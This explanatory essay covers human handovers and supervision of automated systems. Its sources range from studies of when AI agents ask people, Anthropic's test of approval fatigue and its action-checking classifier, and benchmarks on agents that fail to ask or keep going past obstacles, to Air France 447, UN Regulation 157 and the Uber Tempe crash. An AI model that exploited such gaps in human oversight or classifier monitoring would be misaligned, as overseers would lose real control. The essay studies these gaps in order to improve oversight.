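The cost of a handover depends on what else the person is doing. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), Wang, Liu and Wang study several agents that share one human. Each question has a cost for the interruption, another for the answer, and a third for the delay while the agent waits. An agent can also look for the missing information itself, for example in old records. Once it has asked, another search is worthwhile as long as

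chance that the search succeeds × (cost of an answer + cost of the expected wait) > cost of the search

Suppose an agent loses 1 unit for each answer it gets from a person and 1 for each period it waits. If the person is free half the time, the expected wait is two periods, so finding the answer by searching instead saves 3 units. If each search uses up 0.1 units, the agent should keep searching until its chance of success falls below about 3.3%.

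How much an interruption burdens someone affects when the agent should ask. In one of the study's examples, the agent should ask immediately if that burden is at most 1.5 units, but only after three failed searches if it is 8. An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one without, because it can do that work while it waits.

When several agents are waiting for a human's help, a new arrival can change which question the human should answer first. An urgent question can sometimes wait if its agent is likely to find the answer alone. In 864 simulated cases, a scheduling method that accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. The calculation assumes that the human always answers correctly, however many questions there are.

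People who approve an agent's actions all day do not meet that assumption. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. To test how carefully people read these requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

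An automated classifier, which checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. In the inequality, h was 86% and m was 11%, so sending these commands to a person instead of the classifier would have let far more of them through. The testers also caught few of the commands that the classifier missed, refusing only six of those 116.

The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests wear people out, but points out that the classifier still misses 11% of the commands.

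Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. This suggests that people pay more attention and give better answers when asked a few important questions rather than a stream of small ones, though plans may simply contain more to disagree with. In August 2026 Anthropic began using the classifier by default on most of its individual and team subscriptions. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent still goes back to asking the user for approval.

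### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Before that change, according to Anthropic's figures from early 2026, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

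The agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and in 11% to get approval before acting. Asking more on harder tasks fits the inequality, but Anthropic notes that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

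### Whether agents ask at the right moments

A model may recognize that it should ask the user before acting and still not ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had ten models judge proposed actions, such as deleting a file, and then handle the same situations as tasks. Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. When written rules stated what needed permission, the three models tested made the right choice at least 97% of the time. This is a good reason to give agents explicit rules about approval instead of relying on their judgment.

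Newer models also miss many chances to ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users left out some of what they wanted when they asked agents to find information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model did so in more than 5%. Of 609 questions from all the models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

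An evaluation has to count both kinds of mistake, or an agent could score well by asking about everything. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured several essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. They then combined two measures, the share of the gaps that an agent asked about (recall) and the share of its questions that concerned a real gap (precision):

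score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to uncover four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. In the spring, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the facts and 39% when it had to ask for them.

Agents have improved quickly since then. In early December 2026, the best task-completion score on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* was 79.67, by Meta's Muse Wonder, compared with 38.33 for Opus 4.6. These agents are told that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they get stuck.

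Without such instructions, agents may hardly ask at all. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran some of the tasks in commercial programming tools. Stronger instructions to ask, and an extra tool for asking, raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's only from 3% to 15%. Both tools ran models from the spring, which newer ones have overtaken. Still, the results show that the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

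An agent's question, like a takeover request, can also come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents a missing fact at different points in their work. In one set of short tasks, agents that never learned the true goal succeeded at least once in three tries on 40% of the tasks. This rose to 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through and 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through. Learning it after the 70% point had no benefit. Learning which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway. On programming tasks, even a late correction of the goal helped. When the researchers let three models from late 2025 choose when to ask, two first asked around the middle of the task on average, and the third never asked.

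Agents also carry on after seeing that they cannot finish alone. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as files they had no permission to change. Nearly every agent found enough evidence of the obstacle, yet 34.0% kept trying until they ran out of steps. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it, cut that share to 6.7%.

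## What happens when control is handed back

A software agent that asks a question can usually wait for the answer, but a car or an aircraft keeps moving while a person takes over, and its situation may get worse. The person can also finish the physical parts of taking over long before the mental ones.

### The stages of a handover

Suppose a fallback user is reading on a tablet while her car drives itself along a motorway. The lane markings disappear at some roadworks, and the car issues a takeover request.

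| Stage | What the driver has to do | What a researcher can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notice the request | When her eyes first move |
| Attention | Look up from the tablet | When her eyes reach the road |
| Understanding | See that the lane has gone, and find the other vehicles | Nothing directly |
| Decision | Choose whether to brake or steer | Nothing until she acts |
| Action | Put down the tablet and use the controls | When her hands reach the wheel, and when she first brakes or steers |
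| Stable control | Drive smoothly in the right place | Swerving, hard braking, gaps to other vehicles |

The stages of taking back control can overlap or happen out of order. A startled driver may grab the wheel and brake before she has looked at the road properly. Most experiments report a takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines this as the time from the request, or from the hazard if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The measurement therefore stops at the first action, whether or not the driver understands the situation.

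### Air France Flight 447

In one of the best-documented handovers in aviation, a pilot took the controls at once, but the crew never understood the situation. On 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The main account of what followed is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

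About eight minutes before the trouble began, the captain left the cockpit to rest, and the two copilots took over. BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), a shorter note on the flight recordings, found that he had left no clear operational instructions and that the copilots had not explicitly divided the work between them. The copilots expected some turbulence and warned the cabin crew about it. They turned slightly left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar, and slowed down a little.

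An A330 calculates its airspeed from two pressures. A tube called a Pitot probe measures the total pressure, which includes the push of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the pressure of the still air around the aircraft. The difference between them grows with speed. In some high clouds, ice crystals enter the probe faster than its heater can clear them. The total pressure reading then drops towards the still-air pressure, and the displayed speed falls even though the aircraft has not slowed. On Flight 447, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, equivalent to losing about 95% of the pressure difference.

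The aircraft had three probes, each supplying a separate computer. The flight-control computers voted among the three speeds and rejected them all if no two agreed. The autopilot needed valid data from at least two of the three sources. It disconnected at 2:10:05, followed by the automatic thrust. The system worked as a detector, because it stopped the autopilot from flying on a false speed, but the copilots had no time to prepare.

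Losing valid airspeed readings also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. In normal use, an A330's computers translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following a set of rules called a control law. Normal law limits how far the pilot can pitch or bank the aircraft, and keeps the angle of attack below the point where the wing would stall. Flight 447 switched to a version of "alternate law", in which sideways movements of the stick control the roll surfaces directly. A warning still sounds near the stall, but the computers no longer limit the angle of attack to prevent it.

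### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The copilot in the right-hand seat said "I have the controls" as the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he moved the stick left and pulled it back. Within about ten seconds of the other copilot's first remark on the lost speed readings, the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon, compared with about 2.5 degrees in cruise. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and slowed down.

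| Time since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The copilot on the right takes the controls |
| 11 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| About 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 1 min | All three displayed speeds agree |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, and the stall warning soon stops |
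| About 2 min 12 s | The pilot lowers the nose, and the warning later restarts |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The copilot on the left correctly said that the speed readings were gone and that the control law had changed. He saw that the aircraft was climbing and several times asked the pilot flying to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, and the climb slowed to 700 feet per minute. About 44 seconds after the disconnection, the aircraft was no longer rolling out of control and its angle of attack was slightly under 5 degrees. But neither copilot had called for the unreliable airspeed procedure.

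Then the stall warning sounded again. The pilot flying set take-off thrust and pulled the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, and the aircraft stayed in the stall until it crashed, killing everyone on board.

The stall warning became misleading. It sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the stall had become much deeper. The warning depends on the angle of attack, and the computers treated that reading as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, as it now was. When the pilot later lowered the nose, as pilots do to recover from a stall, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. Anyone using the alarm as a guide would have concluded that lowering the nose made things worse. The recording does not show whether the copilot reasoned this way.

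When the captain came back, he had not seen the events of the previous minute and a half, which would have explained the situation. The nose was up, the engines were close to full power and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. No instrument directly displayed the angle of attack, which was above 40 degrees.

BEA traces the accident to a series of events, starting with the blocked probes and then control inputs that destabilised the aircraft. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure, noticed the change in flight path late, and never diagnosed the stall. Most of these failures occurred in the understanding and decision stages. The pilot had taken the controls immediately, so a faster physical takeover would not have helped.

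### What the blocked probes did and did not cause

BEA studied other cases in which A330s and the similar A340s temporarily lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Experience shows that in very severe conditions, ice crystals usually block the airspeed probes for only one or two minutes. If the aircraft is flying level at a safe speed when the readings fail, the crew mainly needs to keep pitch and thrust close to suitable values until the readings return.

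Flight 447 left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, which BEA attributes to mostly nose-up manual inputs. The engines worked throughout, and the control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded. About a minute after the disconnection, the original fault had passed and the displayed speeds agreed again, with more than three minutes left before impact. By then, however, the aircraft was entering a stall that the crew did not recognise.

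The investigators' job was to improve safety, and they left blame to the courts. In April 2023, a French court cleared Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, finding some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). The Paris appeals court overturned that ruling on 21 May 2026 and convicted both companies. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, 2026). Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court (France 24, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, 2026).

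The appeals court therefore held the manufacturer and the airline legally responsible, even though the copilots' inputs led to the stall. A company may still be liable for a failed handover even if a human had the controls at the end.

### How quickly drivers take over

Far more of the evidence on handovers in cars comes from experiments, mostly in driving simulators, than from accidents. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group and set of conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

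To find out what causes the differences, the researchers looked at experiments that compared two conditions directly.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available rather than less | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
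| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover rather than the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the others. Age had no clear effect.

A handheld device has a large effect because the driver has to put it down and move her arms to the wheel. In one experiment, this took longer than noticing the request and working out what it meant.

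Drivers take over more slowly when they have more warning, using the spare time to check their mirrors or adjust their position. An earlier review found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. In an experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took 19.8 seconds on average. Takeover time therefore depends on how quickly drivers choose to act as well as how quickly they can.

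Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which each factor multiplies the takeover time. Its starting point is an urgent request with a sound, on an empty road, to a driver at level 3 or above who is looking at something but has free hands. The model gives 2.15 seconds for that case. Adding a handheld device multiplies the time by 1.26, and nearby traffic multiplies it by 1.20:

2.15 s × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.3 s

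At 108 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 33 metres during the additional 1.1 seconds.

Safety depends mainly on the slowest drivers, and an average can hide them. As an invented example, suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape in which a few values are much longer than the rest. One driver in 100 would then take more than 8 seconds, and about one in 370 more than 10. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had much more variation between drivers.

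The slowest responses may be worse than the published averages suggest, because the averages left out participants who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and drivers may respond differently on a road, where a mistake could hurt them. For these reasons, the researchers warn against using their results to set a safe time limit for all handovers.

### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

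Takeover time alone does not measure how safely a driver takes back control. For example, two drivers might be approaching a crashed car when the automation hands control back to them. One brakes as hard as she can after 1.5 seconds, without noticing the lorry close behind her. The other takes four seconds, checks his mirror and changes lanes smoothly. The first driver has a much shorter takeover time, but she risks being hit from behind.

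Several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that some drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. An earlier review of 11 studies found that longer warnings led to slower but better takeovers, and the researchers considered less than seven seconds of warning insufficient for a fully distracted driver. In another review, of 17 studies, the researchers considered ten seconds adequate but stressed that the driver's state and the situation also matter.

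Researchers can measure the quality of a takeover by how close the car comes to a collision or how sharply it brakes and swerves. But they use many different measures, with no agreed standard, so it is hard to combine the results as Zhang and colleagues did for takeover time. Smooth steering doesn't prove that a driver has understood the situation, since a car may be easy to keep in its lane for several seconds before it reaches the hazard.

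### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have had to choose a handover time because carmakers cannot wait for researchers to settle on a perfect measure. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for automated lane keeping, a level 3 system that drives a car on motorways and similar roads. The first version, which took effect in January 2021, limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour, and the 2023 version allows up to 130. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

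The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". It starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and the car switches off any film or game on its built-in screens. Unless the car has stopped, the warning must become stronger within four seconds and include something the driver can feel. The system keeps driving throughout, and is allowed to slow the car but normally not to stop it.

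If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally no harder than 4 metres per second squared. If the car can change lanes by itself, it tries to reach a safer place to stop, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise, it stops in its lane. The driver can take over at any point before the car stops. Once stopped, the car stays where it is, and the driver must restart it before using the system again.

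At 130 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about another 160 to stop at that rate of braking. If the car knows about an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, which at top speed means at least about 520 metres ahead.

Sudden hazards do not allow this much time. A car approved for 130 kilometres per hour must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in just over four seconds. If it first detects a stationary lorry at that distance, it needs 130 metres to stop when braking at 5 metres per second squared. That leaves about half a second to start braking, and the car must do this itself. The regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre, which may include braking at full force, whenever a collision is imminent, and a request to the driver cannot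 replace it.

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in the experiments and matches the figure from the review of 17 studies. It may still be too short for the slowest drivers, so it matters more that the car keeps control until the driver responds or the car stops. Flight 447's autopilot, by contrast, stopped controlling the aircraft just as it sounded the alarm.

The regulation does not guarantee this protection after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes. The car may then begin stopping immediately and may no longer meet the normal requirements. It only has to aim for a safe transfer to the driver. A severe failure could therefore leave a driver in much the same position as the copilots, with a damaged system and no time to prepare.

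### Checking that the driver is ready

The regulation also tries to ensure that the driver can respond. The car requests a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also check for signs that the driver is awake and available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car requests a takeover.

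A driver might fall asleep just after showing the required signs of availability. With the longest times allowed, 30 seconds would then pass before the warning, 15 more before the takeover request, and at least ten more before the car begins to stop. The car could therefore drive for 55 seconds with nobody available, which is acceptable only if the system can handle everything it meets during that time.

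When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a takeover request, the car must confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off automated driving. For example, it can check that the driver is looking mainly at the road or mirrors. The driver can still switch the system off with its dedicated control, or override it by steering or braking while holding the wheel.

These rules distinguish having hands on the wheel from paying attention, but a camera cannot measure whether a driver understands what is happening. A driver may look straight at a row of traffic cones and not yet realise that the lane is closed. The copilots of Flight 447 were awake, in their seats and looking at their instruments, so they would probably have passed a camera-based attention check.

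The regulation may soon cover fewer vehicles, because GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) records a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new UN rules for automated driving.

### Designing a better handover

Giving people more time to take over has the best support. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, so that a car can detect a hazard before it comes into view. They expect new kinds of alert to help much less. A sound or vibration is clearly better than a light alone, but alerts that also indicated where the hazard was did not shorten takeover times, though they might improve the takeover in other ways.

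More warning helps only with hazards that the system can foresee. A car cannot give early notice of an unmodelled risk.

Keeping the driver's hands free also has good support and few drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues advise against allowing handheld devices whenever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest mounted displays instead. The UN regulation achieves this only partly, because a car can switch off its own screen but can't stop the driver from holding a phone or a book.

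Telling people why they must take over seems sensible, especially after Flight 447. The automatic messages that BEA describes included warnings that the autopilot was off, the automatic thrust was off and the engines' thrust was locked. These all resulted from the loss of airspeed readings, and the crew had to work back to that cause while also flying the aircraft.

The UN regulation requires a request to take over to include a picture of hands on a steering wheel, which shows the driver what to do. The car must also display any failure that affects the system, but text explaining the request is optional. Its data recorder must store the reason for every request, whether a planned event, an unplanned event or a fault, so the car already has much of the information that would help a driver. An explanation takes time to read, though, so it is likely to help more when a driver has ten seconds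 than when she has two.

A system can also hand over control gradually. The regulation allows a car to keep giving some steering help after the driver takes over, and to reduce it over time. On Flight 447, the change was abrupt. The pilot had to start flying by hand just as the aircraft's response to the stick changed, and at first he moved the stick almost from one side to the other to control the roll. We cannot tell from one accident how much a gradual transfer would have helped. Sharing control also carries a risk, because the driver may be unsure how much of the steering the car is still doing.

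An automated system can give people more time to take over by holding a safe path during the handover. When the automatic thrust disconnected on Flight 447, the engines stayed at their last setting until the crew changed it, but nothing similar held the aircraft's pitch and bank. The instruments that measure pitch and bank do not use the Pitot probes, so in principle a simple backup could have kept the aircraft close to level while the pilots worked out what was wrong. Engineers would have to show that such a backup was safe in other failures, since holding the same pitch and thrust would be wrong if the aircraft really were losing speed.

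Practice makes people faster. In the driving experiments, the second takeover was about a second quicker than the first. But it often repeated the same scenario, and participants knew what to expect. An experienced driver on a real road might go months without a takeover request and then get one for a reason she has never seen.

Both of Flight 447's copilots had practised flying with doubtful airspeed readings in a simulator during the six months before the crash. But BEA found that neither had trained for that procedure, or for flying by hand, at high altitude. They also hadn't been trained to work together as a crew of two copilots without the captain. When pilots are told in advance which failure to expect, they practise the response but not the diagnosis. To practise diagnosis, the stage at which Flight 447's crew failed, pilots need exercises in which they don't know what will go wrong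 or when.

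## Whether a human supervisor can catch failures the system does not report

A silent failure triggers no takeover request, so only a supervisor who is already watching has a chance to step in. That is a good reason to have a supervisor, provided people can keep watch.

To catch a silent failure, a supervisor has to be looking in the right place, notice the problem, work out what it means and act in time. Suppose that each of these four steps succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have. Then

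chance of a catch = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

A person who is good at every step would still miss a third of the failures.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation tends to make these steps harder. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants and based her argument on earlier studies instead of running her own.

A designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving the operator with the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate", as Bainbridge puts it. The operator also loses the practice those tasks require. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-judged adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only monitored the plant for a long time may be a novice again, yet has to take over when something has gone wrong and the work requires more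 skill than usual.

Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their supervisors had learned by running plants by hand. Later supervisors would not have that experience.

Supervisors also know less about what the plant is doing at any moment. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act within seconds has no time for this.

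Bainbridge, citing vigilance research from 1950, says that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer decides faster than people do and takes more into account, they cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

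These problems get worse as automation improves, because failures become rarer and operators get less experience with them. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

### How long people keep watching

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) directly tested how well people monitor an automated system. They had 40 people use a flight simulator on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others.

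After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at catching its misses. In a test where monitoring was the only task, however, people caught the misses very efficiently, whatever the routine's detection rate. The lapses therefore seem to occur because people divide their attention, giving it to the tasks that visibly need it and leaving the rest to the automation.

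Giving supervisors no other task may not keep their attention on the system outside an experiment. An experiment needs several failures in half an hour to measure a detection rate, but a real system may run for months without a failure. Over that time, a supervisor with nothing else to do may well find another task.

Researchers call this kind of inadequate monitoring complacency. They also describe automation bias, which is giving too much weight to an automated aid's output. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem the aid did not flag, and errors of commission, where a person follows the aid's wrong advice. Anthropic's testers made errors of commission when they approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

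*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. It finds that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Teams are susceptible to the bias too, so adding a second supervisor may help less than it would if the two supervisors' failures were independent.

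### Which flying skills fade

Pilots who rarely fly by hand might be expected to forget how to move the controls, but other skills seem to suffer more. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had nearly 18,000 flying hours each on average. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (A flight director is a display that shows pilots which control movements to make.)

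The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. Using only the basic instruments during arrival, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses. They missed 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% on autopilot, but that difference could be due to chance.

Navigating without the flight management computer was much harder. All but one pilot tuned the radio beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven missed, by at least two nautical miles, the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot finished without an error. The serious mistakes came from failing to keep track of the aircraft's position and what had to happen next.

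Casner and colleagues also created silent failures. They secretly disabled the warnings that report instrument faults, then introduced three faults.

| Hidden fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
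| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but many didn't resolve it before it affected the flight. The airspeed fault resembled the initial fault on Air France Flight 447. Half the pilots got at most two stall warnings before they dealt with it, and the other half got between four and 13.

The pilots appear to have been flying by hand when the faults occurred, which made the test easier because they were already using the instruments that went wrong. The test was harder in that the copilot, who was working with the researchers, gave no advice, when a real copilot would have given some. The study compares one skill with another and has no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it cannot measure how much any skill had declined.

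During normal flying, a researcher asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounts statistically for about 30% of the variation in errors. Mind-wandering may have eroded the pilots' skills, or less skilled pilots may pay less attention.

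### Skill loss among doctors

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Many doctors now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such a system. After that, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others.

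The study included only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the AI system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) amounts to about one patient in 17 whose adenomas the doctors might otherwise have found.

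The effect remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, did not measurably change. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such skill loss.

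A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
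|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases after adjustment for differences between patients. A modest loss is still possible, partly because some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

Both results can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. They also mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on, a habit that could carry over to days without it. A supervisor is more like the Polish doctors, because the automation stays in use between failures.

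Even so, a colonoscopy without AI is not a silent failure, because the doctor knows the AI is off. A closer test would count the polyps that the AI leaves unmarked while it is running and see how many the doctor finds, but neither study did this.

Skill loss also has to be weighed against what the AI adds. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 points when it is on, and skill loss lowers it by 6 when the AI is off, the overall rate rises as long as doctors use AI for more than 43% of patients. This threshold is rough because the two figures come from different doctors and countries. The AI made no clear difference at Zhou's own hospital, and in Norway it helped only the less experienced doctors.

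### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe was driving itself at about 72 kilometres per hour when a woman began to push her bicycle across the road. The car hit and killed her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software and the human supervisor, whom Uber called the operator, were doing.

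The software predicted an object's path from its past movement and a goal assigned by object type. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It did not assign pedestrians away from a crossing the goal of crossing the road, so it could predict that they would cross only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and tracking their movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been.

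| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
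| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was crossing the whole time, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it treated her as a new object with no history. It never classified her as a pedestrian. A check that compared its predictions with her later positions could have found the predictions repeatedly wrong, but the software had discarded her earlier positions. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

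The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second in an emergency because engineers were worried about false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard while the operator had a chance to take over, but it did not alert her. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and the design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

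The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking system. Uber had disabled it during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

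### What the operator was doing

With that system disabled and hard braking delayed, Uber relied on the operator. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

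About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she had taken control within three seconds. She could respond in time to a problem the system reported, but catching this one, which it did not report, required her to be watching already.

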